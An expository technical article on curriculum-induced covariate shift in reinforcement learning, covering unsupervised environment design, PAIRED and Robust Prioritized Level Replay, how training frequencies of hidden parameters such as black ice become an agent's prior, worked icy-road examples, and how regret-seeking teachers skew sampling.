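# Curriculum-induced covariate shift when environment parameters are hidden from the agent

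## Curricula, hidden parameters and the icy-road problem

Curriculum-induced covariate shift is a mismatch, caused by the training schedule, between the situations in which a reinforcement learning agent trains and those in which people later use it. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Many training schemes add an automatic curriculum, a program that measures the agent's performance and picks its next practice environments accordingly. The practice environments then differ from the ones the agent will meet in use. In principle this difference is harmless, and often useful, as long as the agent can tell which kind of environment it is in. The difference causes problems when the curriculum also changes the odds of something the agent cannot see.

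*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses a self-driving car to explain the problem. Black ice is rare where the car will drive and hard to spot in advance, so the car must choose a speed before it knows whether the next stretch is slippery. Icy roads are harder than dry ones, so one would expect a curriculum that looks for hard cases to include many of them. The car then learns that ice is common and drives slowly in fair weather. This works well on ice but poorly over a year of mostly dry roads. The training results don't reveal the problem, because the slow policy really was the best one for the mix of roads in training.

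Without the extra ice in the curriculum, the car meets ice as rarely in training as in use. It therefore gets little practice on ice, and may drive well on average yet fail to drive safely when ice does appear. A curriculum can also show too little ice instead of too much. When Jiang and colleagues built a simulated version of the task, their standard curriculum showed the agent less ice than random sampling did.

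### Policies, histories and levels

At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: it gives a probability to every available action in every situation. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

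return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly the weight of later rewards falls. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows its current policy.

In a partially observable environment, the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image that shows the bends of the road but not its friction. One image is seldom enough to act on well, so the agent relies on its history τ, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. For example, if the car has already slid twice, that is evidence of more ice ahead. In practice, a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, holds a summary of the history.

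Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the formal object on which this literature rests, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. It is a tuple of eight parts:

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

- A is the set of actions and O the set of observations.
- Θ is the set of free parameters, the features of the environment that can vary.
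- S is the set of states.
- T is the transition function. It takes a state, an action and a parameter setting, and returns a probability distribution over the next state.
- I is the observation function, which turns a state into what the agent observes.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number for each state.
- γ is the discount factor.

Without Θ this is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The designer of a driving simulator supplies everything except the setting of Θ. Each setting θ yields one fully specified environment, called a level. Dennis and colleagues allow θ to change at every time step, as when the free parameters are forces that push a simulated robot, but in the driving example one setting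 holds for a whole episode. It fixes the shape of the track and which of its tiles black ice covers.

The agent never receives θ directly, but it can see the shape of the track through its camera. It cannot work out from its history where the ice is, at least not before driving over it. Parameters like the ice are hidden parameters, written Θ′. The true distribution P̄ is how often each value of θ occurs where people will use the agent, and the curriculum distribution P is how often each value occurs in training. If the simulator showed θ to the agent, a difference between P and P̄ would do far less harm, because the agent could learn one behaviour for ice and another for dry road. Jiang and colleagues noted that, for the same reason, the problem does not arise in curricula over goals, where the agent observes its goal.

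### The game between teacher and student

Choosing training levels by hand means listing every case that matters and giving each a weight, which Dennis and colleagues considered impractical for a complicated world. They proposed unsupervised environment design, in which the designer supplies only the free parameters, and an algorithm produces the distribution over them and keeps adapting it to the agent's current policy. Researchers usually describe this as a game between a teacher, the process that selects or generates levels, and a student, the agent that trains on them. The teacher's payoff determines what sort of curriculum results.

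The simplest payoff is a constant. In this case, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes it, every level is worth the same, so the teacher ignores the student's performance and samples uniformly. This is domain randomization, a term that also covers training on levels drawn from any other fixed distribution. Jiang (2023) recounts in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that it has helped robots trained in simulation work in the real world. However, the levels most useful for learning may come up rarely or never. For example, blocks dropped at random into a grid seldom form a maze. When parameters are hidden, domain randomization has the advantage that it causes no shift if the fixed distribution is the true one. If the designer picked a uniform distribution for convenience, the student still learns the wrong odds, but because of the designer's choice rather than a curriculum.

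At the other extreme, a teacher rewarded for low student returns soon finds levels that nobody can solve, such as mazes whose goal is walled off, and the student learns nothing from them.

Regret avoids this. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return of the best policy for that level minus the return of π:

Regret(π, θ) = V_θ(π*_θ) − V_θ(π)

Here V_θ(π) is the expected return of π on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. The difference is zero on unsolvable levels, where even the best policy fails, and on levels the student has mastered. The teacher therefore gains only by proposing levels that some policy can handle but the student cannot yet.

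In this game, the student follows the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Under this rule, the student chooses the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. Jiang illustrates it with an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The first three columns of figures are profits in dollars. The average weights the three kinds of weather equally, and regret is how much less profit an order makes than the best order for that weather.

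| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

A vendor who maximizes average profit orders medium, and so does one who maximizes the lowest profit. A vendor who uses minimax regret orders large, because the costliest mistake in the table is running short of stock on a hot day. Minimax regret is a rule for deciding without knowing the odds, and it can be expensive for a vendor who does know them. If nine days in ten are cold and the rest are split evenly between warm and hot, the small order earns $242.50 a day on average and the large one earns $142.50. Like the car, the vendor faces a hidden parameter, because the weather is unknown at the time of ordering.

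Dennis and colleagues nonetheless proved two results that explain the rule's appeal. The first concerns Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the teacher's side jointly plays its best response at such an equilibrium, the student follows a minimax regret policy. Training in practice is not guaranteed to reach that point.

Their other result applies when outcomes divide into success and failure, and the reward gap between the two is wider than the spread of rewards within either. If some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy. Maximizing average or worst-case reward does not guarantee this. The result depends on such a policy existing, and hidden parameters can rule it out. If a deadline makes speed necessary on dry roads, ice makes speed fatal, and the two roads look alike, no single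 policy succeeds on both.

The best policy for each level is unknown, so regret has to be estimated. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second student, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first student's return. The teacher and the antagonist both receive that difference as their reward. In one test maze that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained on worst-case levels and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization.

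### Robust Prioritized Level Replay

Robust Prioritized Level Replay (PLR⊥) is the central curriculum method in the hidden-parameter literature. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, introduced it in 2021. PLR⊥ draws levels at random and keeps the ones with high estimated regret, without a second student or a teacher that learns to build levels. Each episode begins with a weighted coin toss, and the loop runs as follows.

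1. With probability 1 − p, the algorithm draws a new level at random and the student plays an episode on it. The student's policy does not change. The symbol ⊥ refers to this blocked update.
2. The algorithm computes a score for the level, an estimate of the student's regret on it, from that one episode.
3. The level competes for a place in a buffer that holds at most K levels. If there is room, it goes in. If the buffer is full, the algorithm finds the stored level with the lowest probability of replay and replaces it if the newcomer has the higher score.
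4. With probability p, the algorithm instead draws a level from the buffer. The student plays it and trains on the result, and the level receives a fresh score.

In the icy driving experiments p was 0.5, so half of all episodes served only to find levels.

The draw in step 4 follows a formula that *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), by Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel, set out for the original, non-robust method. It mixes two distributions over the stored levels:

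P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

P_score(i) = h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β)

P_stale(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Sᵢ is the score of level i. The function h turns scores into priorities, usually as one divided by the level's rank, so the top level gets 1 and the next gets 1/2. The temperature β controls how strongly sampling favours high-ranked levels. In the second distribution, c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode at which the algorithm last sampled level i, so a level's chance grows with the time since it was last sampled. The algorithm includes this distribution because the student has changed since each level was last scored. The staleness coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how the two distributions are mixed.

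The usual settings make the teacher highly selective. Jiang reports β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 for a benchmark of 16 video games. A temperature of 0.1 raises each priority to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level has 1/1024 of the first one's weight in P_score. At any moment, about nine replays in ten would go to the top-ranked level, and most of the variety comes from the staleness term and from changes in scores after each visit. This selectivity can quickly move the frequency of ice far from its true value.

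Jiang and colleagues call blocking updates on random levels counterintuitive, but they justify it with a game between the student and its teachers. A student that also trains on random levels faces two teachers, one rewarded for the student's regret and one whose reward is the same whatever level it picks. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower bounds on return and 1 − p is the share of random levels. Dropping those levels from training removes the excess, and the equilibrium policy is a minimax regret policy.

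That proof assumes true regret, but the algorithm has only the score. The 2021 paper offers two estimators, both of which use the student's value estimate V. Positive value loss also uses the student's temporal-difference error, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than V predicted. For each step, it adds up the errors from that step onwards, discounting the later ones, and sets negative totals to zero. It then averages the results over the episode. The maximum Monte Carlo estimator subtracts V from the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level, and also averages over the episode.

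Neither is close to an exact measure. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and proposed a replacement. However, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the replay formula. The quality of the score matters a good deal when parameters are hidden, because the curriculum drifts towards levels with high scores, whether or not those levels have high regret.

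### Covariate shift and two kinds of uncertainty

The term "covariate shift" comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict an output y from an input x. It means that the inputs follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the relation between input and output, p(y | x), stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. For example, covariate shift occurs when a medical model is trained mostly on older patients and then used on younger ones, provided the same symptoms mean the same illness at every age. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists selection bias and active learning, in which the learner picks its own examples, among the common causes, and a curriculum resembles both.

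The analogy with covariate shift in supervised learning holds if we treat the level θ as the input, because ice has the same physics in training as in use and only its frequency differs. But the agent sees only its history, not θ, and the relation between history and outcome changes when ice is more common in training. The same view of a clear road is then followed by a skid more often in training than in use. Covariate shift requires the relation between input and outcome to stay the same, so the agent faces a different kind of shift, which a larger network or more practice on the same curriculum will not fix.

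Jiang and colleagues call the parameters for which this happens aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the term in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Uncertainty about whether a coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric because it comes from chance, and further information does not reduce it. Someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be removed with a dictionary. They add that the distinction depends on the set-up, since two classes of object that overlap when a learner measures one feature may separate completely when it also measures a second.

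Whether black ice counts as aleatoric depends on what the car can sense. The location of the ice is fixed once the level exists, but it counts as aleatoric because the car's camera cannot detect it in time. It would no longer count if the car had a sensor that measured friction on the road ahead. Jiang and colleagues' definition also covers cases in which the agent could find out the hidden value but would have to sacrifice a lot to do so.

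*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows exactly how the reducibility of uncertainty depends on which data one can collect. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a single unknown bit fixes the labels in a second region. One observation from the second region would reveal the bit, but no amount of data from the first would help. Besides the hidden ice, the icy-road problem has an uncertainty of this kind about how often roads freeze where the car will drive. Weather records can reduce that uncertainty, but no number of simulated episodes can, because the designer and the curriculum set how often ice appears in the simulator.

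### From PAIRED to the 2022 paper

*Prioritized Level Replay*, published in October 2020, gave a heuristic argument for its scores but no guarantee. PAIRED followed in December with the UPOMDP, the game and the minimax regret guarantee. In 2021 the two papers' lead authors worked together on PLR⊥, which gave the replay method a guarantee of the same kind.

That guarantee covers the worst level but does not account for how often each level occurs. The same group soon addressed this gap. At a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues presented *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty in Unsupervised Environment Design*, which named curriculum-induced covariate shift and introduced a first version of SAMPLR, a correction for it. The full paper, presented at the main NeurIPS conference in 2022, defines a shift as problematic when it changes the best policy for some history. Its version of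 SAMPLR trains the student on simulated steps that follow the true probabilities, while the curriculum still chooses the levels.

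## Deciding whether a shift in a hidden parameter changes the best policy

Almost every curriculum makes some levels more common in training than in use, so finding a shift is not yet a reason to correct it. By the criterion of Jiang and colleagues, a shift is problematic only if there is at least one history τ after which the best policy under the curriculum distribution P differs from the best policy under the true distribution P̄:

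arg max_π V(π | τ) ≠ arg max_π V̄(π | τ)

V(π | τ) is the expected return of policy π from this point on if levels follow P, and V̄(π | τ) is the same quantity if they follow P̄. The "arg max" is the policy that maximizes the quantity. Formally, P is the distribution of levels at the equilibrium of the game between teacher and student. In practice, the closest approximation is the mix of levels in the later part of training.

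The criterion is binary, so a disagreement between the two policies that occurs once in a million episodes counts as much as one that occurs at the start of every episode. A designer therefore also has to ask how often the policies disagree and how much each disagreement reduces the return.

### How the odds of a level enter the value of a policy

The value of a policy under the true distribution is an average over the levels the agent might be in:

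V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ)

The last factor is the return of π from this point on if the level is θ, and it does not depend on how common θ is. The weight P̄(θ | τ) is the posterior, the probability of level θ given the history. By Bayes' rule it equals P̄(θ) · P(τ | θ), divided by the sum of the same product over all levels. P(τ | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing this history in level θ. The divisor is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves

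V̄(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P̄(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

Replacing P̄(θ) with P(θ) gives the value under the curriculum. The curriculum changes only this factor. The other two factors describe the physics of ice and the accuracy of the car's sensors. The probabilities of the agent's past actions drop out because the agent chose those actions from its history without access to θ, so their probabilities are the same in every level.

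If the history rules out every level except one, θ*, the likelihood is zero for all the others and the sum reduces to a single term, P̄(θ*) · P(τ | θ*) · V(π | τ, θ*). The first two factors are positive and do not depend on π, so if the curriculum makes θ* ten times as common, the term is ten times as large for every policy and their ranking stays the same. The 2022 paper sets P(τ | θ*) to 1, which is stronger than necessary and usually false, since a history that only one level can produce may still be improbable in that level. In the thesis, Jiang requires only that P(τ | θ*) be above zero.

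The argument also requires P and P̄ to share support, meaning they give non-zero probability to the same levels. An agent that recognizes θ* perfectly may still handle it badly if θ* never appeared in training. Jiang and colleagues assume shared support, but a teacher can break that assumption by no longer sampling some levels.

If the history is consistent with several levels, the probability of each level matters, but a shift in these probabilities need not change the best policy. One action may be best in all of those levels, or best over a wide range of probabilities.

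The sum runs over whole environments, so it also depends on which visible features go together with which hidden ones. Suppose 5% of roads in deployment are icy, whatever their shape. A curriculum might put all its ice on the winding quarter of its tracks while keeping the overall rate at 5%, so comparing overall rates would show no shift. But in training, winding roads would be icy 20% of the time and straight roads never.

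### How training frequencies become a belief

The formulas describe an agent that applies Bayes' rule, but a neural network trained on reward isn't programmed to do so. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training leads to much the same behaviour. In memory-based meta-learning, which the paper analyses, a network with a memory trains on many tasks until it can adapt to a new one within an episode, without changing its weights. Each round of training draws a task θ, clears the memory, runs an episode and adjusts the weights to improve the result. Training on a curriculum of levels has the same form.

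The network never receives θ, so the best it can do is respond to each history τ in the way that works best on average over the training episodes containing τ. Among those episodes, levels with parameter θ occur in proportion to P(θ) · P(τ | θ), where P(θ) is the training distribution. Normalized, these proportions are the Bayesian posterior over θ with the training distribution as the prior.

Suppose a thermometer reads "cold" on 80% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones, and half the roads in training are icy. A thousand episodes then contain about 500 cold readings, 400 of them on ice, so the agent learns a response to cold readings that suits an 80% chance of ice. If 5% of roads were icy, a thousand episodes would contain about 230 cold readings, 40 of them on ice, and the agent would learn a response that suits a 17% chance.

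Ortega and colleagues illustrate the role of the prior with coins of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. After n heads in t tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2). The added 1 and 2 come from the prior, which acts like two imaginary earlier tosses, one head and one tail. When they trained a small recurrent network to predict such tosses, its memory states formed nearly the same grid as a running count of heads and tails. Training on a different mix of coins would change the imaginary tosses. If the new prior were equivalent to eight heads and two tails, the network would initially give heads a probability of 80%, and it would take dozens of tosses of a fair coin to bring that estimate close to 50%.

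For an agent that acts, the counterpart is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected return under the prior and accounts for the information that some actions gather. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that memory-based meta-learners pick up the statistics of the task distribution without observing which task they are in. A curriculum deliberately breaks the usual assumption, spelled out in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks.

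Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to compute the Bayes-optimal answer. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, but they used more memory states than the optimal agents needed. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states although both call for the same prediction. Mikulik and colleagues add that the result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

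This can fail on harder tasks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared recurrent agents trained on reward alone with agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward. One test was the Tiger task, which resembles the icy road. Behind one door is a treasure with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a noisy clue, with a penalty of 1. Both kinds of agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return on bandits and on the easier Tiger tasks, but only the predictive agents came close when the tiger moved and the clues were less reliable. In another task, one arm of a bandit gave little reward but revealed which other arm gave the most. The reward-only agents learned to pull it but failed to use the information consistently.

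de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, likewise found that recurrent agents of the usual kind, which hold a single point estimate of the task, are overconfident. The Bayesian calculation is therefore a good prediction of behaviour in simple tasks and a rougher one where the agent must seek out information. In the latter case, a poor result in use may come from incomplete learning as well as from the wrong prior.

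### The icy road in numbers

Suppose the car must choose one speed for a stretch of road, with these returns:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −40 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 4 |

If the probability of ice is p, driving fast returns 10 − 50p on average and driving slowly returns 6 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 1/12, or about 8.3%, and above that the car should drive slowly. Suppose the true ice rate is 5% and the curriculum's rate is 50%. Without further information, the best policy is to drive fast at the true rate and slowly at the curriculum's rate, so the shift is harmful.

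The thermometer from the earlier example gives the car some evidence before it chooses:

| Reading | Chance of ice, true prior | Best speed | Chance of ice, curriculum prior | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 17.4% | Slow | 80% | Slow |
| Warm | 1.3% | Fast | 20% | Slow |

The two agents agree after a cold reading and disagree after a warm one, which is what the car gets on 77% of real drives. An agent with the true prior slows down only when the reading is cold. Over all four combinations of reading and road, it earns

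0.04 × 4 + 0.19 × 6 + 0.01 × (−40) + 0.76 × 10 = 8.5

The curriculum-trained agent always drives slowly and earns 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.9. Always driving fast, which requires no thermometer, would earn 7.5. On the curriculum's roads in training, however, always driving slowly earns 5.0, more than the 2.2 from slowing only on cold readings.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it does harm. With one thermometer reading, the best policy depends on the curriculum's ice rate as follows:

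| Ice rate in training | After a cold reading | After a warm reading | Return at the true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2% | Fast | Fast | 7.5 |
| 2.2% to 26.7% | Slow | Fast | 8.5 |
| Above 26.7% | Slow | Slow | 5.9 |

A curriculum could show the agent ice on 25% of training roads, five times the true rate, without changing the best policy. Showing too little ice could do harm, because an agent that met ice on only 1% of its training roads would ignore the thermometer and lose 1.0 per drive.

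### When evidence outweighs the prior

The effect of further readings is easiest to follow in odds. A warm reading is four times as likely on a dry road as on an icy one, so each independent warm reading divides the odds of ice by four. The car should drive fast once those odds fall below 1 to 11. The curriculum-trained agent starts with odds of 1 to 1. One warm reading lowers them to 1 to 4, which is still too high, and a second lowers them to 1 to 16, so the agent drives fast. If 90% of its training roads had been icy, it would have needed four warm readings.

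With two readings, the curriculum-trained agent earns 8.2 and the agent with the true prior earns 8.8, so the gap shrinks from 2.6 to about 0.5. Some gap remains because one reading is sometimes warm and the other cold. The two then cancel out and each agent falls back on its prior, so the curriculum-trained agent drives slowly and the other drives fast. The readings must also be independent, because a second reading from the same faulty thermometer adds little.

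Ortega and colleagues give a general version of this for prediction. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true level, θ*, by at most log(1/P(θ*)), where P(θ*) is the prior probability of that level. The average excess over t steps therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t. An agent with the curriculum prior has a total excess loss of at most 1 bit on either kind of road. An agent with the true prior has at most 0.07 bits on a dry road and 4.3 bits on an icy one, so the extra ice in training does make ice easier to recognize.

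However, an agent can predict well without learning which level it is in. If two levels have produced the same observations so far, the agent's relative odds for them are still the ones it learned in training. For example, if black ice gives no sign until the car is on it, the agent will have already chosen its speed based on the prior from training.

An agent may also be able to gather more evidence. Suppose the car can stop after reading the thermometer and test the road surface, which reveals whether there is ice but lowers its return by 1.5. The curriculum-trained agent takes the test after a warm reading, because knowing the surface would raise its expected return from 5.6 to 8.8. After a cold reading it is already fairly sure of ice and skips the test. An agent with the true prior tests only after a cold reading, when ice is a real possibility but still unlikely. In use, the curriculum-trained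 agent gets a return of 7.8, compared with 8.9 for the agent with the true prior. The shift has changed when the agent looks for information as well as how fast it drives. If the test lowered the return by less than about 0.57, both agents would always take it, so both would know the road surface and the shift would do no harm.

### When over-sampling helps

A curriculum that shifts only what the agent can see, such as its goal or the layout of a maze, does not change the best policy, provided the training and target distributions have the same support. It can still change which policy training finds, because training only approximates the best policy, and a policy can look close to the best while failing badly on rare levels.

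In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied one such failure, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward on most training levels, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner, a proxy goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return on that level by more than a constant C. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

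Two theorems apply to policies that observe the level. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger value, β, when the policy is used.

One theorem covers training that maximizes average return on a fixed distribution. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and falls short of the best true return in use by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses no return on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1% of training levels and all levels in use are distinguishing, with C = 0.5, a policy could be within 0.01 of the best in training and lose more than 0.5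 in use. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

The other theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's maximum expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the distribution of levels there. This is because a policy that sees the level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable maximum is zero. A policy within ε of that has expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

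This last step fails when parameters are hidden. In the icy-road example without a thermometer, always driving fast has a regret of 44 on ice and always driving slowly has a regret of 4 on dry road, so neither policy has zero regret on both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their result to partially observable environments, but the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. Their theorem therefore supports regret-based curricula much less for hidden features than for visible ones.

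The experiments tested the theory in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They compared domain randomization with PLR⊥ and with ACCEL, which is related to PLR⊥ but also makes small edits to stored levels.

- In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods were robust at 1%, and some at lower shares.
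- Cheese on a Dish puts the cheese and a dish in the same place on most training levels and apart in the test. Here domain randomization was already robust at 1%, and the regret-based methods withstood smaller shares.
- In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys to open chests. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting too many. Domain randomization again needed about 10%.

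The regret-based methods worked by replaying distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution. ACCEL was robust at every non-zero share of these levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when it had access to each level's true maximum return.

Without that access, ACCEL had to estimate the maximum return from the agent's best past result on the level, as the maximum Monte Carlo estimator does, and it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the teacher passed over the levels the agent most needed. PLR⊥ can replay only levels it has already drawn, so it cannot over-sample distinguishing levels when their share is zero. ACCEL could still prevent the failure in that case, but only when its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

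A designer may sometimes want a shift in a hidden parameter too. Ortega and colleagues note that changing the prior according to the agent's performance can produce risk-sensitive policies, and that caution is desirable when the simulator is an imperfect copy of the world. In the icy-road example, always driving slowly is the better policy if the true ice rate is above 26.7%. A designer who thinks the rate could be that high may accept a loss of 2.6 per drive at 5% as a precaution. The designer should make that choice deliberately, rather than leave it to a curriculum that follows regret.

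### A checklist

1. List every parameter that differs between levels, including those the teacher does not choose directly. A method that replays whole levels also replays the hidden values stored in them.
2. For each parameter, ask whether the agent sees it, can infer it before it has to act, or can find it out at a price. If the agent learns the value cheaply and in time, check only that training covers every value it will meet in use.
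3. For each parameter that stays hidden, compare a bold action with a cautious one and compute the probability at which the best choice flips. If the bold action is better by a in good conditions and the cautious one is better by b in bad conditions, the choice flips at a/(a + b). For the icy road this is 4/(4 + 44) = 1/12. Where the returns are unknown, estimate them by running a bold and a cautious policy in the simulator with the hidden parameter fixed at each value.
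4. Compute the probability of bad conditions after each kind of evidence the agent may have, once from the training frequencies and once from the true ones. Do this separately for each visible setting, such as winding and straight roads, in case the curriculum has tied the hidden parameter to it. The shift is harmful wherever the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the flipping point.
5. Multiply the loss at each such point by how often it will arise in use. If the true frequencies are uncertain, repeat the calculation at both ends of the plausible range.

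## Predicting how a regret-seeking teacher will skew what it samples

A designer can use the flipping point for the icy road to tell which ice rates would do harm, but also wants to know before training which rate the curriculum is likely to produce. For a teacher that maximizes regret, much of the answer follows from how regret is defined. Regret compares the student with the best policy for each level, and the best policy for an icy level drives as if it knew about the ice. A student that cannot see ice falls short of this standard however well it has trained. The teacher therefore keeps choosing levels with hidden parameters after the student has nothing left to learn from them, because those levels still produce regret.

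### The T-maze

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. The goal is on the left in some levels and on the right in others, and the student cannot see which. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. If the student turns left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. Its worst-case regret is lowest at q = 1/2, where both values equal 1, and further training cannot reduce it.

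Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. One policy can learn to solve them all, but even a student that solves none has a regret of only 0.9. T-mazes produce more regret, so at equilibrium the teacher samples each kind of T-maze half the time and never samples ordinary mazes.

Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A student that guesses at the junction has a maximum regret of 1.0 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so it satisfies the minimax regret rule equally well in both cases. The curriculum also no longer contains the levels that would produce the more capable student. Stagnation does damage when the student could still improve on other levels that it can tell apart from the T-mazes.

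### Avoidable and irreducible regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues split expected regret into a part that training can remove and a part that it cannot:

G(π; Λ) = [max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)] + min G(π′; Λ)

Λ is a distribution over levels, G is expected regret and V is expected return. The maximum and minimum are over all policies π′ available to the student, which choose actions from the history without seeing θ. The bracket is the avoidable shortfall, the gap between the student and the best such policy under Λ. The last term is the irreducible regret, which even that best policy has.

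For the icy road without a thermometer, the irreducible part depends on the share of icy roads as follows:

| Share of icy roads | Return if the driver knew | Best return without knowing | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 8.3% | 9.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If half the roads are icy and the student always drives fast, its regret is 22, of which 20 is avoidable and 2 is irreducible. As the student improves, the avoidable part shrinks and more of the teacher's reward comes from the irreducible part, shown in the last column. Irreducible regret peaks when 1/12 of the roads (8.3%) are icy, the rate at which the best speed changes. The two speeds are equally good on average at that rate, so not knowing whether a road is icy causes the most regret there.

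When one yes-or-no parameter is hidden and the student has no evidence about it, a teacher that measures regret exactly pulls the parameter's frequency towards the flipping point. The curriculum will contain too much ice if the true ice rate is 5%, and too little if it is 30%. It will not become all ice, because a student that meets only icy roads drives slowly and has no regret on them.

Even a small shift of this kind can substantially lower the student's return. At the equilibrium, the student drives fast on one trip in twelve and slowly on the rest, which equalizes its regret on the two kinds of road. The curriculum has moved the ice rate by only 3.3 percentage points, but at the true rate of 5% this policy earns 6.0 per drive, compared with 7.5 for always driving fast.

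Training may not settle at the equilibrium. While the student drives fast, an icy road gives the teacher a payoff of 44. Once the student slows down, the payoff for ice falls to 0 and a dry road gives 4. The teacher can therefore switch back and forth, as happened in a task from Jiang and colleagues where the student had to guess which fruit was right to eat.

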